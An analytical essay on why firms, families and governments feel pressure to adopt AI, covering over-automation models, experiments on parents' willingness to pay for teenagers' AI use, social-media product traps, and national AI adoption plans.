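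Better AI can even widen that gap. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm also automates to take customers from its rivals. When every firm does this, market shares stay the same, but each firm has automated more. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place.

### Policies that change the choice and policies that do not

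The next table applies the paper's formulas to the seven firms. It compares policies only by whether they bring the firms' choice to the joint optimum, and leaves out administrative costs and all other effects.

| Policy | Firms' choice | Highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income or a tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.8 | 69% | 60% |
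| Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms act together | 50% (the four), 65% (the rest) | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income pays people the same whether or not they have lost a job, so it adds a fixed sum to every firm's sales and does not change which level of automation is most profitable. It could even make the problem worse if higher sales attracted more firms into the industry, since each would then bear a smaller share of the loss. Wage insurance does help, because it goes only to people who have lost work and so raises η.

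A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. At a rate of 25%, a firm keeps three quarters of its profit at every level of automation, so the level that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly from 30 percentage points to about 9. Firms automate slightly more when workers are retrained, but layoffs do less damage, so the level that is best for them jointly rises towards the level they choose.

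Worker shareholding has a smaller effect. Workers spend part of their dividends on the industry's products, so each firm bears a larger share of the loss it causes. But even giving workers all the profits reduces automation by only four points. Firms would not offer this voluntarily. Workers spend half of each dollar they receive on the industry's products, and each firm makes a seventh of those sales, so a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about seven cents in sales.

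Severance pay won by a firm's own workers makes automation more expensive, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which aren't part of that bargain. A deal among firms can include those rivals. If four of the seven firms coordinate, they cut automation to 50% and each gains 0.028 instead of 0.016. But the three outsiders each gain 0.046, and a member that cheats by automating 65% gains 0.039. Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals cannot easily see how much a firm has automated, and that threatening to retaliate does little to deter cheating when the investment is hard to undo. They add these arguments to a single-round model, and the arguments are weakest for an industry with a few large firms that announce their layoffs publicly.

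That leaves a tax equal to the harm each firm does to its rivals by automating, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. The tax here is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 per automated task. The firm now weighs its saving of 0.70 against 0.30 in tax, 0.05 in lost sales and the cost of integration, and stops automating at 35% of tasks. If AI also raises output, the tax has to be higher, because firms would also automate to take market share from each other.

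The tax takes 0.105 per task-position from each firm, which leaves it 0.044 worse off than with no automation. Only if the government returns the money in equal lump sums does each firm end up with the full 0.061. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, and point out that successful retraining would shrink the tax over time. In that case owners can count on only the part of the money that comes back to them as sales, so they may well oppose a tax designed to save them from themselves. (Whether one country could levy it alone is a separate problem, since automated work can move abroad.)

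### Owners' spending, other industries and cheaper goods

Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), an economics newsletter post, disputes a Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs cause a crisis in 2028. Falk and Tsoukalas cite that scenario, though the post does not address their paper. The post argues that money firms save on wages does not vanish, because every dollar of output is income to someone, and owners either spend their income or save it, which finances investment such as data centres. This is correct as an accounting identity, but the identity also holds during a recession. It does not guarantee that owners and investors will spend as much as the laid-off workers did.

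Falk and Tsoukalas tested a version of their model in which owners also buy the industry's products. Even if owners spent half their profits on them, the seven firms would automate 61% instead of 65%. But the test counts only spending in the same industry, and a dollar an owner spends on building work is income for builders. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single industry understates the problem because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. A model with several industries would also have to count owners' spending in all of them, so the problem could turn out to be larger or smaller.

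The model also has only one industry, so setting λ to 0.5 means that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry they work in. Accountants and programmers don't do this. If λ were 0.01, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 0.6. The model makes better sense if the "industry" stands for a whole consumer economy, but then even a monopolist in one real industry bears almost none of the lost sales, because its former staff bought mostly other things. The prediction that fragmented industries over-automate the most depends on workers being important customers of their own industry.

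The calculation of losses also leaves out buyers of the product. In the basic model, firms produce as much as before, and the price falls until everything sells. Suppose outside customers spend 10 in total and each firm has one task-position. The price is then 1.81 at the joint optimum and 1.70 when firms choose separately. Buyers save exactly the revenue that firms lose from the lower price. Laid-off workers still end up with less, because their share of the output falls from 21% to 16%, but outside customers get more goods for the same money. Part of what firms would gain by limiting automation together is therefore a higher price, as in a cartel. Falk and Tsoukalas are right that both workers and owners lose, but they concede that their measure, which counts money and not goods, understates consumers' gains when AI raises output.

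Falling wages offer only partial relief. They make automation less attractive, but they also leave the remaining workers with less to spend.

### New jobs and missing estimates

The result reverses if automation creates enough well-paid work. If η is 1.2, so that workers as a group earn more than they lost, each automated task adds 0.1 to the industry's sales. Firms then automate 71% of tasks, although 80% would be best for them together, because most of the extra sales go to rivals. The right policy would be to subsidize automation. Economic Forces gives the example of bank tellers, whose numbers rose after cash machines arrived because cheaper branches led banks to open more of them.

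Falk and Tsoukalas consider values of η below 1 more likely and cite research showing that displaced workers suffer large and lasting earnings losses. But wage income also rises when an electrician who was never laid off moves to better-paid work on a data centre. Studies of displaced workers don't count such gains, so estimates of η based on them may be too low.

The paper does not estimate the gap empirically. It proposes looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. It acknowledges that job losses have so far been too small for such a test, which fits what executives told Yotzov and colleagues. There are signs of trouble for young people, however. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19%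 lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable shortfall, and the OECD judges that language models have played a limited role in young people's difficulties.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, comes closer to measurement, using a model in which prices and wages adjust and households save. In the model, automation lowers consumption if it mainly replaces low-skilled work, makes retraining harder, makes existing equipment obsolete and enriches a narrow group of owners. It raises consumption if productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with US data puts the economy near the boundary between these outcomes. Changing one assumption, so that AI helps people move into skilled work instead of hindering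 them, raises consumption substantially. Bayraktar does not test whether firms automate more than is good for them collectively, but the result shows that the effects of automation depend heavily on quantities economists have not yet established.

### A trap that firms could talk their way out of

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) respond to Falk and Tsoukalas, doubting that automating is always the dominant choice. In their model, a firm either keeps a full team that works with AI or replaces part of it. A full team costs more but earns more from each additional customer, because people can adapt the service, check it and take responsibility for it. It therefore pays for itself only if there are enough customers, which depends on how many other firms still pay wages.

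For example, suppose wages are fixed, a team of staff earns a firm 1 more per customer, and replacing the team saves 90. If all firms keep their teams, each has 100 customers. A team then brings in an extra 100, which is more than the 90 saved by replacing it, so no firm wants to automate. If all firms automate, local spending falls and each has 80 customers. A team would then bring in only 80, which is less than the 90 it would cost, so no firm wants to rebuild one. Both situations are stable, but every firm earns more in the first. The tipping point comes when half the firms keep their teams.

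This is an assurance game, in which firms automate defensively. Firms reorganise at different times, and from the same starting point, a firm may lay people off or hire depending only on which it expects other firms to do. Falling wages make teams cheaper to rebuild, which narrows the range of conditions in which both outcomes are stable, but Banerjee and Wang find that falling wages do not generally eliminate that range.

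Firms' incentive to automate depends on how well AI works alone. In Banerjee and Wang's illustrative calculation, firms keep their teams whatever others do as long as AI needs a good deal of supervision. With highly autonomous AI, firms could either keep their teams or automate. With still more autonomous AI, they automate whatever others do, and Banerjee and Wang place Falk and Tsoukalas's result in this last case. The parameters draw loosely on US data, including the ratio of revenue to payroll in professional services, so the calculation does not show where any real industry stands today.

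The distinction matters for policy because, in the middle region, credible promises or temporary support for firms that keep their staff could shift the whole market away from automation, and the market would then need less help. Once automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, no promise would hold. The model also treats the market as a city or region whose firms' owners and AI suppliers spend their money elsewhere. This answers the objection about owners' income more convincingly than treating the market as a single industry, because the income is no longer spent locally. Each line of business in the model has only one firm, so the harm does not depend on industries being split among many firms.

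### Other routes to too much automation

Automation can go too far even without competition between firms. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) model displaced workers who need time to move to new work and have trouble borrowing in the meantime. Suppose automation lowers a worker's income by 10 this year and raises it by 12 next year. If she could borrow 10 at 5%, she would repay 10.5 and come out 1.5 ahead. Without a loan, she may fall behind on the rent. A firm that values the future at the market rate of interest doesn't take into account whether she can borrow, so it automates too quickly.

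In the quantitative version of Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation improves welfare by 4%, and the gains remain important even when the government provides generous social insurance. They make explicit that their case for a tax depends on the government being unable to fix workers' borrowing problems directly. If it could, this reason for slowing automation would disappear, whereas in Falk and Tsoukalas's model the problem remains even when everyone can borrow freely. Beraja and Zorzi's tax is also meant to protect workers during the transition, while Falk and Tsoukalas would tax automation even if nobody cared about workers.

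Firms may also deplete knowledge they all rely on. Catrinescu gives the example of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answered one another's questions and from which the first language models learned much of what they knew about code. It received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models appeared, but it sped up afterwards as developers found it quicker to ask a model. Each developer's choice was sensible, but together these choices cut off most of the supply of new questions and answers for models to learn from. It is uncertain how much this will harm later models, since companies can now learn from the work people do inside their AI tools.

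*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, makes a broader argument, using working hours as an example. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that technical progress would bring a 15-hour working week. Productivity has since risen about eightfold, yet people work roughly twice the hours he expected. Dasdan argues that when productivity rises, a firm does better by expanding output than by shortening hours, whatever its competitors do, even though all firms would be better off if they all shortened hours. The paper treats this as one case of a "structural tragedy", which has five conditions: several independent actors, choices that affect the others, a dominant incentive to seek advantage, a better outcome under joint restraint, and obstacles to enforcement.

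Two of those conditions, the dominant incentive and the better joint outcome, already define a prisoner's dilemma, so the paper mainly needs to show that firms face such payoffs. Its list of confirming cases is weak support for this. The list includes bank runs, but a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw hers, so a bank run is an assurance game, which has different remedies. The history of working hours also only partly fits the theory. By the figures Dasdan cites, annual hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 by 2000, and most of that fall came before the 1970s, though firms were competing throughout. Dasdan also cites research that attributes most of the difference between American and European hours to labour regulation and unions, which bind all competitors at once. The paper regards such rules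 as costly and liable to erode, but they have given many Europeans shorter working hours for decades.

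## Why individuals use AI when others do

Individuals compete for grades, jobs and publications, but a person may use AI only because it saves her time or helps with something hard, like a doctor who uses it to finish her notes faster. If she uses it to protect her rank, she is in positional competition, where one person's gain is another's loss. If a teacher grades on a curve and AI adds five marks to every essay, nobody's grade changes. An employee whose manager insists on AI, such as a software developer ordered to double her output, has less choice, because she could lose her job for refusing, whatever her colleagues do. An agreement among classmates not to use AI would relieve the pressure on a student who fears for her rank, but it would take a useful tool away from a student who wants help, and it would do nothing for the employee.

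### Students who want help

Most students describe a private benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the 634 students they analysed, 82.5% used AI for academic work, 68.5% believed it improved their understanding of course material, and 56.4% believed it helped them finish assignments on time. Only 37.6% thought it improved their grades, while 59.2% saw no effect. Among users, 80.3% had AI explain concepts, the most common use, and 23.5% had it write essays. A student who is stuck on a proof with no professor to ask wants an explanation whether or not her classmates have one.

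Grades still seem to matter. Contractor and Reyes compared groups of students, such as men, or graduates of public schools. In groups where the share who believed that AI improves grades was 10 percentage points higher, AI use was 6.2 points higher. For the belief that AI improves learning ability, the same gap went with 4.9 points more use. These are correlations between group averages, and students who already use AI may come to believe in its benefits because they use it. Students also estimated their peers' AI use fairly accurately. On average they guessed that 65.2% regularly used it for schoolwork, and the true figure was 61.6%, so any fear of being left out had a basis in fact.

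### What parents would pay

A survey cannot easily distinguish teenagers who use AI for help from those who use it to keep up with others. An experiment can hold the tool fixed and change only what other people do. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues did this in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, with about 2,000 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The setting is realistic, since most American teenagers already use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026).

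Each parent stated the most she would pay for her teenager to have a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60. The researchers then carried out the choice for one participant in a hundred. They drew a random sum of money, and the parent got the subscription if her stated value was higher than that sum. Otherwise she got the money. Under this rule, a parent does best by stating her true value. Suppose she values the subscription at $25 but says $15, and the researchers draw $20. She then gets $20 instead of a subscription she values at $25. If she exaggerates, she may get the subscription when she would rather have had the money.

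Parents answered four times, imagining that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers promised to apply the answer for the scenario closest to the true share, so any of the four could count. In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every 10 points of peer use. It rose by more than 60%, or around $11, between the 20% and 80% scenarios, according to *AI for homework* (2026), an announcement from ECONtribute, the German research cluster involved.

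The average across the four scenarios was about $23, so the fitted line runs from roughly $17 when a fifth of other teenagers use AI to $28 when four fifths do. Most of the value therefore remained even when few peers used it. Some of that $17 must be private benefit, but some may be positional, because a child who has AI when his classmates do not can get ahead of them. The $11 increase measures only what other children's use adds.

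One rival explanation is that parents take other families' use of AI as a sign that it works. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), a working paper, reports a further experiment that tested this by telling 674 American parents, truthfully, that about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in an earlier sample from their state used AI. Parents who heard the higher figure rated the product's quality only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale and supported a ban about as often as the others. Both differences could be due to chance. The parents do not seem to have taken popularity as a sign of quality, which makes fear of falling behind the more likely explanation.

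The dollar figures warrant some caution. Only 49.9% of participants passed a comprehension question about the payment rule, and the researchers excluded the rest. Nearly 95% of the teenagers in the main experiment had already used AI, so most parents were putting a price on an upgrade from a free plan. The parents also saw the four scenarios together, which may have encouraged them to give four different answers.

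### What a warning changed

Before naming a price, every parent in the main experiment read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half also read about a field experiment in which high-school students with access to an AI model later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. Reading about that experiment lowered parents' estimate of AI's effect on students' later test scores by about 16 percentage points relative to the other group's, and on average these parents now expected AI to harm those scores.

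Parents who read the warning as well as the benefits were willing to pay $0.36 less on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But they were more likely to say they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools and that all learn as they had before. Of these parents, 57% said so, compared with 44% of those who had read only about the benefits.

Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, a summary from the business school where Imas works, concludes that campaigns to inform parents of the risks may not change behaviour. A second experiment, with 999 parents, weakens that conclusion. Its design was nearly the same, but nobody read about the benefits, and this time the warning lowered willingness to pay by $4.22, or about 19%. The drop was roughly $6 when 80% of peers used AI and $2 when 20% did. Bursztyn and colleagues call the effect relatively muted, but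 19% is a substantial drop for one paragraph of text to cause. Warnings may fail mainly when parents also hear about the short-term benefits. Since companies that sell AI to families advertise those benefits, the main experiment may still be more realistic.

The support for a ban also needs careful interpretation. A majority of parents preferred one only after reading about a single harmful result, which came from unrestricted use of AI. The same field experiment found little or no lasting harm from an AI tutor that guided students without giving them answers. The question about a ban covered every kind of AI tool, and parents could say yes without giving up any money.

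Even so, 458 of the 993 parents preferred a ban but let their own child use AI. Asked why, about 20% of them gave reasons that the researchers classed as social pressure, the largest category. These roughly 92 parents made up less than a tenth of the whole sample. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound, because people write short answers and leave things out. But the category also included parents who thought a teenager should know how to use something so common, which need not involve any rivalry. About 11% of the 458 said they had no control over their child's use, and 2% said the school required it.

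### Which game the parents are in

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Their model assumes that AI helps a child's schoolwork now but weakens skills the child will need later, and that children without it fall further behind as more of the others use it. In an example with invented numbers, a parent's outcome is 0 when no child uses AI. If the other children use it and her son does not, he falls behind and her outcome is −20. If he uses it too, he regains 15 in schoolwork but loses 10 in later skills, so her outcome is −15. She lets him use AI because −15 is better than −20, but she would vote for a ban because 0 is better still.

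In general, a parent is caught in this way when two things hold. The short-term gain from AI must exceed its price plus the long-term loss. It must also be smaller than that sum plus the cost of falling behind. Here the tool is free, and 15 lies between 10 and 30. (The full model adds a cost to each child from the weaker skills of the others, which makes a ban more attractive still.)

In the same example, a warning can leave demand unchanged. Suppose it persuades the parent that the long-term loss is 14 rather than 10. Her son's AI use then leaves her at −19, which is still better than the −20 she would get if he stopped, so she lets him continue. But a ban would now be worth 19 to her, up from 15. If the warning had convinced her that the loss was 16, she would have stopped him from using AI. Information can therefore also reduce demand in this model, as it did in the second experiment.

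Whether this is a true prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a parent would still choose AI for their child if no other child used it. That depends on how large a head start the only child using AI would get, which the model does not specify. In the table below, a large head start is worth 12 and a small one 6, before subtracting the long-term loss of 10.

| | No other child uses AI | Other children use AI |
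|---|---|---|
| **Child does not use AI** | 0 | −20 |
| **Child uses AI (large head start)** | 2 | −15 |
| **Child uses AI (small head start)** | −4 | −15 |

The parents are in a prisoner's dilemma if the head start from AI is large, and in an assurance game if it is small. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 200 parents what they would do if no other child in the class used AI tools, and a majority said they would be unlikely to let their own child use them. By their own account, then, most of these parents are in an assurance game, and families in one class could agree to hold back without needing to punish anyone who broke the agreement. However, the answers were hypothetical, and parents in the main experiment would pay about $17 for their child to have premium AI when only a fifth of others used it, so a real class probably contains both kinds of parents.

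### TikTok, Instagram and Maps

Three of the same economists had earlier found a stronger version of this pattern in social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of a product market trap, a product that people use because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. They argued that the usual measure of a product's value, which is what a person would pay to keep it while everyone else goes on using it, cannot detect such a trap. If other people's use harms those who stay away, this measure counts avoiding that harm as a benefit of the product.

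In their experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, they asked each user of a platform three questions. The first was how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while her peers kept theirs. The second was how much she would need if the other participants at her university were also offered money to deactivate, so that some would probably leave. The third was how much she would pay, or need to receive, for all participants on her campus, including her, to deactivate. As in the parents' experiment, the answers could have real financial consequences. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same team, gives the average results for current users.

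| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Peers carry on as before | $55 | $47 |
| Some peers leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone on campus leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

The figures in the TikTok column can be treated as payoffs in a game. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Leaving alone would cost her another $55, for a total of −$79. She therefore stays on a platform that she would pay $24 to remove. People who did not use TikTok were even more eager to be rid of it. Of these non-users, 83% would have paid something for a campus-wide deactivation, although they had no habit of their own to break.

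The students were also asked directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without each product. For TikTok 57% said yes and for Instagram 58%, but only 5% did for Maps, a navigation app that the researchers included for comparison because it has no social side. Among Instagram users who preferred a world without it, 76% gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. These answers did not always match the ones students gave with money at stake. For example, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence when money was at stake, but only 33% of them said they would prefer a world without it. College students may also feel more social pressure than older adults. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together.

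AI tools are closer to Maps than to social media in that they are useful even to someone who uses them alone. A social network is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it, and the falling values in the first two rows of the table reflect this. If a whole campus left TikTok, few students would be tempted to return alone. A chatbot explains calculus just as well when nobody else has one, and the only student who has it also gains an edge. A shared decision to give up AI is therefore harder to sustain than a shared break from TikTok. People would also lose more by it, because they would give up private benefits of the kind the Middlebury students described.

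Public opinion seems to place AI somewhere between the two. A YouGov poll covered in TechRadar's *It's not just you* found that 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, as would 55% of those aged 18 to 24. The figure for young people is close to the one for TikTok and Instagram, though the two surveys used different questions and took place in different countries. Wanting AI gone also isn't enough to make it a trap, since someone who has never used a chatbot may want it gone because of its effect on jobs or the electricity supply.

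### Rules that only some people obey

Middlebury has no college-wide AI policy, and each teacher or department sets its own rules, so students there have experienced partial restraint. In written comments, many complained that outright bans are unfair. They described a prisoner's dilemma in which students who comply fall behind those who secretly break the rule. Contractor and Reyes agree, warning that blanket bans put conscientious students at a disadvantage.

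But the same survey suggests that a ban reduces the pressure on most students without removing it. When a class allowed unrestricted use, 52.5% of students said they would be likely to use AI, compared with 13.4% when the teacher prohibited it. Under the ban, an honest student would therefore face far fewer classmates with AI. Those who still used it would be the least scrupulous, however, and each would gain more from cheating because fewer others did. People also tend to understate how often they would break a rule, so the true gap between the two figures is probably smaller.

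Software engineering researchers feel pressure to use AI more from the people who judge their work than from their rivals. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2025) surveyed 457 researchers who had published in the field's leading journals and conferences. Of these, 74% used generative AI for research and 7% did not use it at all. The survey also found that 55% felt pressure to use it and learn about it, and 58% felt pressure to link their research to it or to collaborate with AI researchers. It is unclear whether the last two percentages include people who do not use AI in their research.

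The second kind of pressure is to study AI, which a researcher can do without using it to write her papers. One respondent wrote that in a project proposal "you MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant". A funding body that created this expectation could end it for every applicant at once, without applicants having to trust one another. Early-career researchers were more likely to use generative AI in their work, at 86% compared with 66% of those at an advanced stage. People without a permanent post have more reason to worry about keeping up, though they may simply be more comfortable with new tools.

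### Cover letters that stop working

Widespread use of AI can also destroy the signals people use to compete. A cover letter is useful to an employer partly because writing a good one takes effort. Suppose a good letter takes an able applicant one hour and a weak applicant five, and passing for able is worth three hours' work. Only able applicants will then write good letters, and employers can rely on them. If AI cuts the time to five minutes for everybody, both kinds of applicant will send good letters, and employers can no longer use the letters to tell them apart. Nobody can safely stop sending good letters, because a careless one still counts against the applicant.

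Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. Before language models became widely available, employers would pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market and simulated what happens when written applications carry no information. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

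Employers and the most able workers lose here, but weaker applicants get more work, and everyone saves time on writing. Applicants would therefore disagree about a ban, unlike the parents in the model above, who would all be better off under one. But an employer doesn't need applicants to agree, because she can set a short supervised test to get back the information their writing used to provide.

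### Disapproval, regret and refusal

Other people's opinions can also discourage people from using AI. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll report four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI at work, and participants who read about employees using AI largely did judge them that way. In a hiring exercise, managers who seldom used AI were less inclined to choose candidates who used it regularly, but managers who used it often were not.

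This penalty slows adoption less than it first seems to. It falls only on use that others can see, so people have a reason to hide their use, and hidden use is what the Middlebury students resented. The penalty should also fade as more managers use AI themselves. Disapproval can hold back adoption while few people use AI, but once most people do, they may start to disapprove of those who don't.

Anticipating regret also reinforces whichever habit is already common. In *Norm Theory* (1986), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller asked people to compare two men, each robbed by a hitchhiker. One often gave lifts to strangers and the other almost never did. Most respondents expected the second man to feel more regret, because he had broken his usual habit. By the same reasoning, in an office where nobody uses AI, an employee who sends a client a chatbot's mistake will blame herself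 for having tried it. Where everyone uses it, an employee who misses a deadline because she did the work by hand will wish she had used it too.

Some people still refuse to use AI. In The Ontarion's *ChatGPT costs more than a monthly subscription* (2025), a student writer and editor had resisted using ChatGPT for her work, though she thought it would probably save her hours. Others, known as "AI vegans", avoid generative AI altogether. Many of them are artists who object that companies trained these systems on other artists' work without consent. Such people see using AI as a drawback in itself, so a rival's advantage does not automatically change their minds. Refusing is also easier for people who never started using AI than for those who have let a skill lapse.

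AI use varies by field. At Middlebury, 87.4% of natural science majors used AI but only 59.5% of language majors did. AI may be less useful for learning to speak Russian than for debugging code, and people who chose a subject because they enjoy reading and writing have less reason to give those tasks to AI.

One person who refuses AI does little to ease the pressure on others. If the relationship between peer use and willingness to pay that Bursztyn and colleagues measured for whole states also holds within a class of 30, one child who gave up AI would lower peer use for each of the other families by about 3 percentage points and reduce what they would pay for it by roughly 60 cents. If ten children gave it up together, what each remaining family would pay would fall by about $6, more than half of the gap between the 20% and 80% scenarios. A group of friends could agree to give it up together,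 and a school rule or a union contract can achieve the same among people who have never met.

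## Why governments push AI adoption

Governments could make rules that relieve firms and families of this pressure, but many are urging everyone to adopt AI faster. They want economic growth, they fear that rival armed forces will use AI against them, and they do not want to rely on foreign suppliers for something their economies need. Some of these motives depend more than others on what other countries do. A country whose tax office works better with AI gains whether or not its neighbours adopt it. But a government that wants to overtake another country is in positional competition, so it can lose even while its own economy grows.

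### Ding's case for spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a major technology widely matters more for national power than inventing it. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that no country can easily keep all the innovations in such a technology to itself, and that productivity rises only as many industries adopt it. The rival "leading sector" theory holds that countries rise by dominating new, fast-growing industries.

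Ding compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain spread machinery through many trades because it had plenty of mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain, by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to a New Yorker article by Chang Che that Princeton University Press quotes. CSIS notes that French and German engineers developed the steering wheel and a better carburettor, but Americans built the assembly lines and roads that created a mass market for cars.

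The third revolution, in computing, is the most useful test because the theories predict different outcomes. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and prominent commentators expected it to threaten American economic leadership, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding found that Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with their American counterparts, while those that used it intensively fell far behind. The industries that use a technology matter so much because they are far larger than those that make it. If the makers account for 5% of an economy and their productivity grows by 10% a year, they add half a percentage point to national growth. Growth of 1% a year in the other 95% adds nearly a full percentage point.

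Ding argues that the spread of a technology depends more on a broad supply of people with ordinary engineering skills than on a few brilliant inventors. He judges the United States better placed than China to build that supply for AI, but he criticises both governments. He thinks American export controls on AI chips pursue the wrong goal by trying to monopolise innovation, and that direction by the Communist Party will make it harder for small Chinese firms to find their own uses for AI.

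*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts that governments can use it, because they can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight and the benefits take decades to arrive. He also finds the theory "devoid of politics", since it ignores who wins and who loses as a technology spreads. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which training systems are effective. Otherwise, a country's success at spreading a technology becomes the only evidence that its training was good. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact form of these systems, which has changed from one industrial revolution to the next.

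David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan's population was too small for it to catch up. Ding answers that Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, a larger share than China's roughly 65% today. This shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that slow use of computers held it back. Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform its economy, and that reluctance could have slowed both computing and growth. Three revolutions are too few to separate such causes. Even if Ding is right, his theory supports training engineers rather than pressing every office to use a chatbot.

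### National plans and what they count

China has the boldest targets. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued an "AI Plus" plan that calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation. It includes AI education at every level of schooling, support for Chinese AI chips, public money and more tolerance for trials that fail. A follow-up plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, provides for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

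The CSIS commentary by Goel and Pearl misleadingly describes the 2030 figure as a 90% national AI adoption target. The State Council lists AI-powered phones, computers, cars, wearables and household appliances among smart devices, so a family could help meet the target by replacing an old phone. The target also doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, firms or devices. An American official who thinks it means that nine in ten Chinese firms will soon rely on AI will overestimate how much the United States must increase adoption to keep up.

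The nearest available measure of progress is the number of people using generative AI, rather than the number of devices. People's Daily's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026) puts the number of users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 17.6% a year earlier. By the end of June 2026 it had passed 700 million, or more than half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). China added about 100 million users in those six months, after adding some 350 million in the previous twelve. Most of this use is casual, and 76% of users ask AI to answer questions. Adoption is less advanced in industry. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* reports from the same Chinese study that just over 30% of large manufacturers use AI.

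The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance in AI and identifies slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as a bottleneck. Its remedies include test environments with lighter rules, shared standards and a "try-first" culture in industry, but it sets no numerical target for firms. AI use among American firms has kept rising since then, but it was already rising before the plan, so the plan may explain little of the increase. Goel and Pearl propose that universities train young people who cannot find good jobs to install AI in local businesses, and that the government reward those universities with more generous research overheads. Their proposal is much closer to Ding's recommendations than a numerical target would be.

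The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make a strategic decision, and mobilises about €1 billion. An older European Union goal is for 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm that only stores files in the cloud counts towards that goal, so it is no better than China's goal as a guide to AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

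Many countries that build few or no frontier models also have AI programmes. *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* (Lee, 2026) describes several in Asia. Singapore is paying for infrastructure, training and trials in public services. India hopes to lead in AI applications, and Malaysia wants to become a regional AI hub by 2030. South Korea, which has larger ambitions as a developer, is putting AI into its shipyards, car plants and chip factories. Lee, a former adviser to South Korea's president, attributes these efforts partly to ageing populations and shrinking workforces. A country with too few nurses would want AI even if no other country had it. However, South Korea's aim of becoming one of the top three AI powers is positional, because only three countries can achieve it.

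### The security dilemma

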